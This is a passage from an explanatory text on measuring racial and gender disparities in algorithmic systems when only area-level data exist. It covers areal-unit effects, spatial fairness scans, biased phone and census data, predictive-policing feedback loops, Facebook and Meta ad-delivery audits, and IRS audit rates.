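In 2024 the US Department of Justice alleged that large landlords had used software from RealPage to coordinate rents. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, 2026) examines whether the effects differed by race. It compares the share of rental homes owned by five landlords named in the case with rent growth from 2019 to 2023, across 665 census tracts in ten metropolitan areas. Within the same metropolitan area, rents grew 5.9 percentage points more in majority-minority tracts with a high concentration of these landlords than in comparable white tracts.

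This does not establish an algorithm's impact on minority tenants. The data record who owned the buildings but not when the owners used the software or which rents it recommended. The rent index covers whole ZIP codes, so neighbouring tracts often share one outcome and the 665 tracts provide fewer than 665 independent observations. Even the basic association between the landlords' share and rent growth is uncertain. Its *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no association, is 0.030 if tracts are treated as independent and 0.086 after allowing for similarities within metropolitan areas.

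The race of the landlords' tenants is also unknown. The study therefore supports only a claim about neighbourhoods, that rents rose faster where these landlords and minority residents were both concentrated. The evidence for that claim is modest. Rents for individual buildings before and after each landlord adopted the software would show much more about its effect on prices. Establishing who paid those rents would require the landlords' tenant records or a survey of their buildings.

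## Errors from boundaries, populations and records

Every estimate so far relies on three inputs being correct: the area boundaries, the make-up of the population in each area, and the count of outcomes. An error in any of these carries into the estimated gap and usually cannot be detected from the totals.

### The modifiable areal unit problem

Most area boundaries exist for administrative convenience. Moving them can change a statistical result even when nothing about the people living there has changed. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, traces the name to a 1979 study by Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor, although other researchers had noticed parts of the problem in 1934.

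Openshaw and Taylor found a correlation of 0.35 across Iowa's 99 counties between the Republican share of the vote in 1968 and the share of residents over 65. They then used a computer to merge the counties at random into larger zones thousands of times, and recalculated the correlation for each map. Rerunning the experiment with slightly different data, for which the county correlation is 0.22, gives correlations from −0.36 to 0.99 across 1,000 random maps of six zones. With 48 zones, the range is 0.04 to 0.50.

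Part of this variation is the effect of scale that Robinson found in the illiteracy data. The average correlation rises from 0.22 for counties to 0.59 for six zones. But maps with the same number of zones also give different correlations, purely because their boundaries differ.

Area boundaries can change estimates of the group gap *D* but not *D* itself, which compares individuals. Suppose the invented city published combined figures for pairs of areas.

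| Published areas | Minority shares | Flag rates | Neighbourhood gap | Regression gap | Regression gap with 20 more flags in Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four separately | 10%, 30%, 60%, 90% | 6%, 8%, 11%, 14% | 3.7 | 10 | 10.7 |
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 20%, 75% | 7%, 12.5% | 3.0 | 10 | 11.8 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 50%, 45% | 10%, 9.5% | 0.03 | 10 | −10 |

Merging Area 1 with Area 4 and Area 2 with Area 3 produces two zones that look almost alike. Gamma, the segregation ratio, falls to 0.0025 and the neighbourhood gap to about 0.03 points. The plain bounds become as wide as they would be with only the city-wide total.

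The regression gap is 10 points on every map only because the four areas lie exactly on a line. The last column shows the estimated gap if the system flags 20 more people in Area 3. The estimate barely changes with four areas, but on the third map it changes from +10 to −10, because the regression extrapolates from a 5-point difference in minority share to a 100-point difference.

Whoever chooses the reporting areas can therefore hide a pattern, deliberately or not. An agency that reports by benefits office might produce the third map without thinking about race. *The Markup*'s block-level check of PredPol showed that even block groups can hide a difference in exposure.

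According to *The modifiable areal unit problem in political science*, the best defence is to have a theoretical reason for using a particular unit. For an AI system, the appropriate unit would be the one at which it makes or distributes its decisions, such as the office whose staffing limits the number of investigations. The article's second-best option is to repeat the analysis with several sets of boundaries. An auditor can do this by merging small areas in many ways and reporting how much the estimate changes, but can't split large areas without finer data.

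### Scanning the map for unfair regions

Some computer scientists search many possible regions at once so that they don't have to choose boundaries. *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as spatially fair if its outcomes are statistically independent of location. The paper's test is based on a method that epidemiologists use to find clusters of disease.

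For each candidate region, the auditor compares two explanations of the data: one rate everywhere, or one rate inside the region and another outside. With *n* people in the region, *p* of them flagged, and totals of *N* and *P*, the score is

score = ℓ(*p*, *n*) + ℓ(*P* − *p*, *N* − *n*) − ℓ(*P*, *N*), where ℓ(*p*, *n*) = *p* ln(*p*/*n*) + (*n* − *p*) ln(1 − *p*/*n*)

In the invented city, Area 4 alone scores 12.7, and Areas 3 and 4 together score 17.4, the highest of any combination. To find out whether chance could produce such a score, the auditor keeps everyone in place, reassigns flags at random with the city-wide probability of 9.75%, and records the highest score on the map. After repeating this many times, the auditor compares the real score with the simulated ones. Because each simulation also takes the highest score, the test allows for the fact that a long enough search will always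 turn up an odd-looking region. (The paper prints its decision rule backwards, declaring a system fair when the *p*-value is low, but its experiments apply the rule the right way round.)

An earlier measure, the average variance of outcomes across many ways of dividing the map, had no such protection. Sacharidis and colleagues tested it on two artificial datasets, a fair one with random outcomes and one with twice as many good outcomes in the left half of the map as in the right. The fair dataset scored as less fair because sparse areas with a handful of extreme results inflated its variance.

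They applied their own test to 206,418 mortgage applications that Bank of America decided in 2021, approving 62%. On a grid of 100 by 50 cells, 59 cells differed significantly from the rest of the country. The most extreme was in northern California, where the bank approved 84% of almost 8,000 applications. When they instead scanned 2,000 overlapping squares of different sizes, 700 differed significantly.

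These results don't show whether the bank treated any racial group worse. The scan uses no data on race, although American mortgage records generally include it. Higher incomes among applicants could explain the result in northern California, and Sacharidis and colleagues present such regions as places to investigate further.

The invented city shows that a scan reveals little about differences between groups. The scan singles out Areas 3 and 4 with the same score whether minority residents are flagged 10 percentage points more often than others (the regression estimate) or 1.4 points less often (the reversal). With local quotas, every area has a flag rate of 10%, so the scan detects nothing even though the system discriminates in all four areas.

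### Later tests of spatial fairness

A follow-up by the same group compares pairs of areas that are similar in legitimate characteristics but differ in the protected one. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method requires information on individuals' attributes, and that someone redrawing the map could still dilute an unfair area by merging it with fair neighbours. It also notes that neither paper measured how reliably its test finds unfair regions.

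Lettich and colleagues extend the scan to combinations of places where people spend time. In their example, people who regularly visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block get loans 40% of the time, compared with 60% for everyone else. Their test can find such a combination without data on anyone's religion, but it needs a record of each person's movements, and the people it finds may share little besides their routine.

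*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that outcomes may cluster for legitimate reasons. It proposes that the regulator declare, before anyone looks at the outcomes, how much regional variation a fair system may show. The auditor then links people with similar qualifications and counts the pairs in which the person living where the protected group is more concentrated got the worse outcome. Chance produces some of these pairs, so the auditor simulates fair outcomes for the same population to estimate how many to expect.

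In tests on artificial cities of 800 people, the audit wrongly flagged 15.9% of fair systems when the definition of fairness did not allow for legitimate clustering, and up to 21.0% when the threshold came from another population. Calibrating each audit to its own city reduced this error rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%, near the intended 5%. However, the calibrated audit detected only 22.4% of the unfair systems, so a pass would be weak evidence of fairness.

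This method needs individual records, and even then it compares people by the make-up of the area where they live, not by their own group. If qualifications were unrelated to group, the local quotas in the invented city would probably pass this test too, because living in Area 4 does not make anyone more likely to be flagged than living in Area 1.

### Residents and users

The census counts residents, but an AI system deals with applicants, drivers or claimants. Suppose the fraud system scores only people who claim benefits, and the four areas have 300, 400, 550 and 700 claimants. The 60, 80, 110 and 140 flags are then 20% of claimants in each area. Regression gives a gap of 10 percentage points between groups when flag rates are calculated per resident, and no gap when they are calculated per claimant.

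Either figure can be the right one. Flags per resident reflect the whole burden on the people of an area, including the part that arises because more of them claim. Flags per claimant are closer to what the system does with the people it scores. It is a mistake to divide flags by claimants and then use the minority share of residents, since the share among claimants may be quite different. Only the agency or a survey of claimants can supply the share among claimants.

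Some AI systems affect people who are passing through an area, as facial recognition does on London's shopping streets. Mobile-phone data might show who was there. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tested one of the best-known sources, the counts of visits to shops, schools and other places published by the American company SafeGraph. SafeGraph collected locations from about 47 million devices through phone apps, and health officials and researchers used its figures widely during the Covid-19 pandemic.

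The company had already checked its data for bias. It guessed each device's home block group from where the device was at night, assigned race in proportion to the block group's racial makeup, and concluded that the data were "well-sampled across demographic categories". Because this check also uses the neighbourhood model, it would not show whether white residents of a mixed block group were, for example, twice as likely as their black neighbours to use the apps.

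Coston and colleagues used polling places on election day because voting records show how many people came and who they were. They matched 539,607 people who voted in person in North Carolina in November 2018 to 558 polling places. To get each place's coverage, they took the number of devices on election day, subtracted the average for the day before and the day after, and divided by the number of voters.

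Coverage was lower where more voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) and where more were non-white (−0.11). These correlations are weak, but both were more negative than on any of the 40 ordinary weekdays used for comparison. If officials had distributed masks according to phone traffic, polling places with older and less white electorates would have received 37% fewer masks than their share of voters warranted, and those with younger and whiter electorates 33% more.

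The data were also very noisy. Polling places with about 20 extra devices had from 300 to 2,300 voters. This noise alone is a good reason for an auditor not to use phone counts to describe the crowd on a single street.

Coston and colleagues say that their result concerns places. Older voters may carry fewer phones, or they may live in rural areas with poor reception, where phones go unrecorded whatever the owner's age. Officials deciding where to send masks face the same shortfall in both cases, but an auditor who wants to know whether the data under-represent older people as individuals needs to know how many older and younger people were recorded within each area, which area-level data do not show.

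### Survey error and census noise

Even the right population may be badly measured. The American Community Survey publishes 90% margins of error, so a margin of 16 points on an area's minority share means a standard error of about 10. Random error of this kind flattens the regression line. With *e* for the error, the estimated gap shrinks on average by the factor

Var(*x*) / [Var(*x*) + Var(*e*)]

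Minority shares in the invented city have a standard deviation of 30 points, so a standard error of 10 points would reduce the regression gap only from 10 points to 9. But if a small group's share had a standard deviation of 5 points across areas and the standard error was also 5, the estimated gap would be half the size it should be. An auditor who relied on the shared-sign assumption to use the regression estimate as the upper end of a range could then set that end below the true gap.

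Random survey error does not shrink the neighbourhood gap in this way. The gap's numerator is the covariance between minority shares and flag rates, and the error leaves this covariance unchanged on average. Its denominator depends only on the city-wide minority share.

The Census Bureau also added random noise to the 2020 census counts to stop anyone from working out individual answers, then adjusted the results to remove impossibilities such as negative populations. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, measured the resulting error using test files in which the Bureau had applied the method to the 2010 census. The population of the average voting precinct was off by 18 people (1.0%) in the less noisy file and by 33 (1.9%) in the noisier one.

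An error of 18 people would change Area 2's flag rate from 8.0% to 8.1%, which is trivial compared with bounds 35 percentage points wide. Kenny and colleagues were more worried that the adjustments systematically moved people between areas in the data, making the map look less racially varied. When they reran the evidence from a voting-rights case over a New York school board, the noisy data led them to identify too few minority voters and draw fewer majority-minority districts.

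These figures describe test files, not the counts that the Bureau finally released. After criticism from these researchers and others, the Bureau had announced changes that it said would reduce error for larger areas but increase it for single census blocks. Auditors should therefore be especially wary of block-level counts.

A June 2026 order has since banned the Census Bureau from using statistical noise to protect privacy, Wang (2026) reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. The Bureau still has to keep answers confidential, so it may have to withhold tables instead. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials have conceded the ban will prevent the Bureau from publishing some data. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and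 Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that the American Community Survey could be affected.

For an audit, a small random error in a block group's population is probably better than having the Bureau stop publishing the block group's racial make-up. An auditor can allow for the error, but without the racial make-up has to use larger areas, which have wider bounds.

### Drug crime in Oakland

A fraud system's log of flags accurately records what the system did. Records of crime or fraud are less reliable because they contain only what somebody noticed and wrote down.

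Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined what happens when a prediction system learns from such records. To estimate drug crime in Oakland, California, without police data, they started with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics. They then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each square of a grid used illegal drugs. The estimated rate was fairly even across the city, but police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

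They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have selected each square for extra patrols. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a further simulation, they assumed that patrols would increase the crimes observed in a targeted square by 20% and fed those crimes back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

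The exposure figures are straightforward, but the comparison with drug use is less reliable. It uses national survey rates, which cannot show whether people in one part of Oakland use more drugs than similar people in another. It also assumes that people commit drug offences where they live, as *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a post from Lum's research group, HRDAG, acknowledges. If many users buy drugs in West Oakland but live elsewhere, some of the concentration in the police records reflects real offending there.

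Critics objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. This only partly answers the objection. Drug offences rarely have a victim who calls the police, so reports of them depend much more on where officers patrol than burglary reports do.

A model like the one in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) illustrates the feedback loop. One officer covers two regions and chooses between them each day according to past crime counts. Suppose both regions have the same true crime rate, but the records start at 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. The first region gets 60% of the visits, so on average it accounts for 60% of newly recorded crimes, and new data never correct the initial imbalance. If the first region's true rate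 is even slightly higher, its share of visits drifts towards 100%. The loop requires officers to follow the predictions, though, and The Markup found little sign that they did.

### Crimes that victims do not report

According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers at the scene report about 6%. The police then decide whether to record a complaint. In one study of Kensington that the paper cites, the police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

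Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied this problem in a 2021 simulation based on surveys of crime victims in the districts of Bogotá, Colombia. They generated crimes, removed those that victims would not have reported, and trained a typical hotspot model on the rest. Even without feedback from patrols, predicted hotspots moved from high-crime districts where few victims went to the police to districts where more victims did.

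If one district has 150 robberies and victims report 20% of them, the police know of 30. If another has 80 and victims report half, the police know of 40. A system trained on these records would send more patrols to the safer district. Under-reporting can therefore leave a disadvantaged area with too little protection, while heavy patrolling of drug crime brings it too much police attention. The same city may have both problems.

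Simulations that assume equal reporting cannot detect errors caused by differences in reporting. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) applies one reporting probability to every neighbourhood of Baltimore, which removes crimes without changing their expected distribution across the city. The paper acknowledges that different probabilities would affect its results.

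### Why better inference cannot repair the records

Suppose that one in five residents of the invented city, in both groups, has made an error on a benefit claim. Investigators check everyone the system flags and find every error among them. Suppose also that the regression is right about the flags, so the system flagged 285 minority residents and 105 others, regardless of who had made an error. The investigators then find errors by 57 minority residents and 21 others, which is 3% of the minority group and 1% of the other group.

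An auditor with only area totals for these errors would try to estimate the two percentages. A perfect method would return 3% and 1%, as would a complete list of names, although both true rates are 20%. Ecological inference estimates how recorded outcomes divide between groups, but here the distortion arose before anyone added up the records by area. If investigators find a share *r* of the minority's errors and a share *s* of the others', the best possible estimate of the gap is *rb* − *sw*, where *b* and *w* are the true rates. Neither the area totals nor the individual records of found errors include *r* or *s*.

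If the city trained its next system on these records, it could rate minority residents as three times as likely to make errors. An auditor who used the same records to measure risk might then conclude that the higher flag rate was justified.

Dividing the errors by the number of people investigated, instead of the number of residents, gives 20% for both groups. This works only because the flags in the example were unrelated to who had made an error. Real investigators and systems target suspicious cases, so the error rate among the people investigated depends partly on how they were selected.

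Comparing areas with one another does not supply the missing shares either. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for places whose crime records differ from those of otherwise similar places, and warns that such a difference is not an estimate of the missing crime. If all the similar places under-report to the same degree, none of them will stand out.

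The auditor can still calculate how unequal the recording would have to be to explain the result. The ratio of the recorded rates equals the ratio of the true rates times *r*/*s*. Here the recorded ratio is 3, so the auditor could infer a true ratio of at least 1.5 if there were good reason to believe that investigators were at most twice as likely to find a minority resident's error. To estimate *r* and *s* directly, the city would have to investigate a random sample of residents, including people the system had not flagged.

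## Experiments that control who is compared

An auditor who cannot get individual outcomes can sometimes choose which individuals the system evaluates. Suppose the auditor has a public register that records race, and the agency in the invented city agrees to run its fraud system on any list of residents the auditor submits but reports only how many it flags in each area. The auditor could submit only minority residents from Area 4 and only other residents from Area 1. The number of flags in each area would then be the number for that group. Gamma is 1 on this list, and the area totals leave no hidden cells.

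The two groups on the first list live in different areas, so a difference between the areas would look like a difference between the groups. The auditor therefore submits a second list with the areas swapped. The two lists together include people from both groups in each area, so the average of the two gaps equals the average within-area gap in Areas 1 and 4. The table applies this to the three sets of hidden cells that fit the city's published totals.

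| Hidden cells | Gap in points, Area 4 minority and Area 1 others | Gap in points, Area 1 minority and Area 4 others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | +10.0 | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| Neighbourhood model | +8.0 | −8.0 | 0 |
| Reversal | +5.3 | −32.0 | −13.3 |

Two lists distinguish these three versions, which the published totals could not do. Repeating the exercise with Areas 2 and 3 would fill in the remaining hidden cells and give the city-wide gap. A benefits agency is unlikely to offer this service to outsiders, but advertising platforms sell a similar one.

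### Facebook's reports by region

An advertiser on Facebook could upload a list of names and addresses, which the company matched to user accounts. Everyone matched was eligible to see the ad, but an auction algorithm selected who saw it based on the advertiser's bid and the ad's predicted relevance to each user. Facebook reported the number of viewers by age, gender and region, but not by race.

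In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) used Facebook's regional reports to infer viewers' race. They built audiences from North Carolina voter records, which include race, and used six media market regions. The first audience had 400,000 White voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham regions and 400,000 Black voters from the other four, which included Charlotte and Greensboro. A viewer reported in Raleigh was therefore White, and one reported in Charlotte was Black. A second audience of the same size had Black voters from the first two regions and White voters from the other four.

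Gamma was close to but not exactly 1, because voters move and travel. About 10% of the delivery went to people outside all six regions, whose race the researchers could not infer. Some voters had presumably moved from one set of regions to the other. If 5% of each group had moved this way, gamma would be 0.81, and the measured difference between the groups' rates would be 10% too small.

Advertisements with the same target audience, budget and timing reached very different groups of people. An advertisement for country music albums reached an audience that was 80% White, and one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% White. The audience was 72% White and 90% male for lumber jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. For housing, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% for cheap houses to over 72% for luxury rentals.

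The housing result is the strongest evidence on race because only the housing advertisements ran on both the original and the swapped audience. The job and music advertisements ran on a single larger audience whose White voters all came from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham regions. If people there were more interested in lumber work, regardless of race, the White share of the lumber audience would have been higher. The gender figures do not have this weakness because Facebook reported gender directly.

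### Paired advertisements

A neutral algorithm can still deliver an advertisement unequally, because one group may have more Facebook accounts, be online more or cost more to reach. Ali and colleagues showed the effect of cost by running an identical advertisement with different daily budgets. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest, which fits the theory that advertisers compete harder for women and that ads with small budgets lose those auctions.

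The solution is to run two advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and audience, and compare them with each other instead of with an even split. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of women among the people who saw each one, the measure is

skew = *s*₂ − *s*₁

If reaching women is expensive that day and they make up only 40% of the viewers of both advertisements, the skew is zero. If they make up 35% of the viewers of one and 45% of the other, the price of reaching women cannot explain the 10-point difference, since both advertisements faced the same competition.

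Users' reactions could still explain the difference, if men clicked on one advertisement more often and the algorithm responded. To test this, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image. Men made up 43% of the audience for the invisible masculine pictures and 39% for the invisible feminine ones. Viewers could not have reacted to the pictures, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

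Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, paired jobs with similar requirements but different workforces, so that a platform could not defend a skew by saying that its algorithm finds qualified people. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. On Facebook, men made up a significantly larger share of the audience for the Domino's advertisement than for the Instacart one. LinkedIn did not report gender, so the researchers inferred it from location by building audiences with men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half, and swapping the counties in some audiences. They found no significant skew on LinkedIn.

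The LinkedIn result does not prove that LinkedIn's algorithm was neutral. The smallest samples in the study had about 340 views per advertisement, and at that size two shares near 50% must differ by about 7.5 points to be statistically significant. Only about 12% of the uploaded names matched a LinkedIn account, so the audience was also much smaller than the list.

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) later applied the method to race and education. The study paired for-profit colleges with public ones that were about as easy to get into and also taught online. Black students made up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges nationally and 14% at public ones. Meta, Facebook's owner, showed the for-profit advertisements to relatively more Black users, and the difference was significant in two of three pairs. It was larger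 when the advertisements used images like those in the colleges' own campaigns. The researchers acknowledge that familiarity with a college's name might explain some of the difference, though they tried to limit that effect by choosing non-elite colleges and an audience unconnected with the colleges' locations.

Pairing detects only differences in how an algorithm treats two advertisements, so the results depend on which two the auditor chooses. If an algorithm showed every job advertisement to too few women, it would affect both members of a pair equally and the measured skew would be zero.

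### What Meta changed

Facebook had already agreed in 2019 to stop housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting people by age, gender or ZIP code. This did not affect the delivery algorithm. In June 2022 Meta settled a federal lawsuit over housing advertisements, denying wrongdoing but paying a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, as Reuters (2022) reported. It also agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System. This compares the people who are seeing an advertisement with the people eligible to see it, and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer together. The settlement measures the remaining difference as

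variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of eligible views − group's share of actual views|

Eligible views are all the views of any advertisement on Meta by eligible users over the previous 30 days. If eligible views are split evenly between men and women, and an advertisement's views are 40% by men and 60% by women, the variance is 10%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements by sex and 81.0% by estimated race, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but not to education advertisements.

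The official reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance using totals that Meta supplied and ran no advertisements of its own. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system independently with the region method. They ran the same advertisement with and without the system, which they turned on by labelling the advertisement as housing. Racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, but with it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15.

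Those figures slightly overstate the system's effect, because the researchers did not know Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average delivery of the advertisements that had the system on. Those advertisements were therefore bound to look close to it. The raw shares are more convincing. An advertisement for a hair product reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black when labelled as housing. The audience was still 55–60% Black when the advertisement was labelled as a job or credit advertisement, so the voluntary extension had much less effect.

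Meta's system also reduced the number of people reached by about 10% on average and raised the cost per person by 12%. When the researchers instead split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, they usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. They also criticise the settlement for counting views instead of people, because an advertisement that 100 men saw once each and one woman saw 100 times would count as perfectly balanced.

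### When the auditor must infer race

Where voter files do not record race, an auditor can estimate it from names and addresses, but some people will then be put on the wrong list. In a sample of North Carolina voters, Imana and colleagues found that 47% of those the usual method classed as Black were White, and 14% of those it classed as White were Black. They prove that if an algorithm responds to people's actual race, these errors make any skew look smaller than it is. The errors cannot create a skew where none exists, because they affect both advertisements in a pair equally.

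Suppose an auditor targets 30,000 people, half classed as Black and half as White. A neutral advertisement reaches 6.5% of everyone, and a skewed one reaches 5.85% of Black people and 7.15% of everyone else. The researchers' formulas then give these expected results, where a test statistic above about 1.64 counts as significant:

| Race on the lists | Black share, skewed advertisement | Black share, neutral advertisement | Skew in points | Test statistic |
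|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 45.0% | 50.0% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Inferred, uncorrected | 48.3% | 50.0% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Inferred, corrected | 28.8% | 33.1% | 4.3 | 2.9 |

The corrected shares are lower because only about a third of the people on the two inferred lists are really Black.

The correction solves the accounting identity. One list is 50% Black and the other 14%, and the auditor knows how many people on each saw the advertisement. That gives two equations with two unknowns, the rate at which Black people saw the advertisement and the rate for everyone else. This is in effect ecological regression with lists in place of areas, and it likewise assumes that each group's rate is the same on both lists. A Black person whose name and address suggest a White person must be as likely to see the advertisement as any other Black person. An algorithm that relied heavily on address would break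 this assumption, and the corrected skew could then be too large.

In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the uncorrected test missed a wide range of skews that the corrected test detected, including one where the advertisement reached 4.8% of Black people and 8.2% of White people. The uncorrected test missed fewer skews when the audience was larger, or when the auditor kept only people whose race could be inferred with more confidence.

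Some of this improvement is illusory. Solving the equations magnifies chance variation along with the skew, but the significance test treats the corrected counts as if someone had observed them directly. With the error rates above, the corrected test would report a skew against Black users in roughly one in five neutral pairs by chance alone, instead of the intended one in 20. Imana and colleagues say they correct only for the expected error and leave its variance to future work. For now, an auditor should use the corrected figures to estimate the size of a skew and the uncorrected test to decide whether there is one.

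### Software against analysts in Los Angeles

An experiment can also control which system people face. Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles police tested the software that became PredPol. Every day, the software and a police analyst each produced a map of 20 boxes where burglaries and car crime were predicted. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing its source. The same neighbourhoods had both treatments on different days, so differences in population or crime between neighbourhoods could not bias the comparison.

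*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared the arrests. The police had recorded each arrested person's ethnicity, so the researchers did not need to use regions as proxies for ethnic groups. The table adjusts North Hollywood's figures for its smaller number of software days.

| Division | Black or Latino share of all arrests, analyst days | Same, software days | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Same, software days | Arrests per 100 crimes in boxes, analyst days | Same, software days |
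|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 80.4% | 80.0% | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 72.4% | 72.4% | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 96.1% | 97.3% | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but so did reported crimes there, because the software picked places with more crime. Arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in Foothill.

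The division-wide shares are a weak test of the software, because the boxes accounted for only 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on software days. There were few arrests inside the boxes, so estimates from them are imprecise. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the software's, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. The software's boxes had twice as many arrests with similar minority shares, so more people from each minority group were arrested in them. Across the three divisions, the number of Black people arrested was 82 in the analysts' boxes and 182 in the software's.

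It is also unclear whether the software caused those extra arrests or chose places where officers would have made them anyway. Both maps existed every day, so the researchers could have counted arrests in the software's boxes on days when officers carried the analysts' map. A higher count in those boxes on software days would have shown that sending officers there caused the extra arrests.

The trial tested whether software changed the disparity in arrests relative to human analysts, so it cannot show whether the policing was equal. If officers arrested too many Black people on analyst days and just as many on software days, the comparison would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the trial did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They limit their conclusion to software trained on reports of burglary and car crime, and suggest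 pessimism about systems trained on arrests or personal data.

The researchers had an interest in the results. Brantingham and Mohler also worked on *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), which reported the trial's effects on crime. The R Street Institute notes that several of that paper's authors had a financial stake in PredPol. The random draw limits how much this interest could have affected the data, but it does not limit the researchers' choice of which comparisons to publish.

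Without records of ethnicity, the trial would have shown only whether the number of arrests changed. Likewise, if the invented city switched its fraud system on and off at random, the totals might show that the system caused 20 extra flags in Area 3, but not which group received them.

### Access, cost and platform rules

The advertising experiments depend on a platform that accepts lists of named people and reports delivery by region, and a platform could stop doing either at any time. Platform rules also restrict what auditors can test. Meta can reject housing advertisements that lack the housing label, so Imana, Shen and colleagues could not run real ones with the system off. They instead used advertisements for hair products, golf, colleges, insurance and financial services, and labelled these as housing.

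Each advertisement cost $20 to $50 in most of these studies, but a full set costs far more. Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, argue that the financial and operational costs of such designs are too high for many public bodies. They worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google, and used Google's gender labels instead of voter records. The advertisements had reached too many users labelled male. But Google labels some users "unknown", and these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so an audit that drops them may miss people the agency particularly wants to reach.

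The findings apply only to the audience the auditor built. The racial results above describe Black and White registered voters in North Carolina whom the platform could match to an account. They do not cover Hispanic or Asian users, people who are not registered to vote, or other advertisements for the same kinds of jobs and homes. Ali and colleagues found that their own lumber advertisements went mostly to White men, but were careful not to claim this of all lumber advertisements.

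## Audits that added individual records

Agencies and companies often record every decision but not the race of the people concerned, so an auditor with access to the records still has to infer race. The fullest example is how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects taxpayers for audit. Researchers studied this first with county data and later with individual tax returns, so comparing the studies shows what the individual records added.

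### Tax audits by county

Bloomquist (2019), a retired IRS economist, estimated how heavily the IRS audited each US county over the tax years 2012 to 2015. ProPublica's *Where in The U.S. Are You Most Likely to Be Audited* mapped the results. Humphreys County, Mississippi, which is poor and mostly Black, had the highest estimated audit rate. The ten counties with the highest rates had about 4.6 audits per 100 taxpayers over the four years, and 79% of their residents were nonwhite, compared with 2.5 audits per 100 and 7% in the ten counties with the lowest rates.

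Bloomquist had no county audit counts and instead estimated them by multiplying the IRS's published national audit rate for each kind of tax return by the number of those returns in each county. For 2015, Bloomquist assumed that in every county the IRS audited 1.37% of returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers, and 0.37% of most other returns with incomes under $75,000. The map therefore shows mainly where people claim the credit. Bloomquist warned that the estimate for a single county might differ significantly from the real figure.

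The map correctly showed that the IRS's focus on auditing claims for the earned income tax credit (EITC) falls heavily on poor Black counties in the South. In 2021, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the IRS had audited a disproportionate number of EITC claims in five southern states, including Mississippi. But the map could not show whether the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others, because its estimates used the same audit rate for every claimant in the country.

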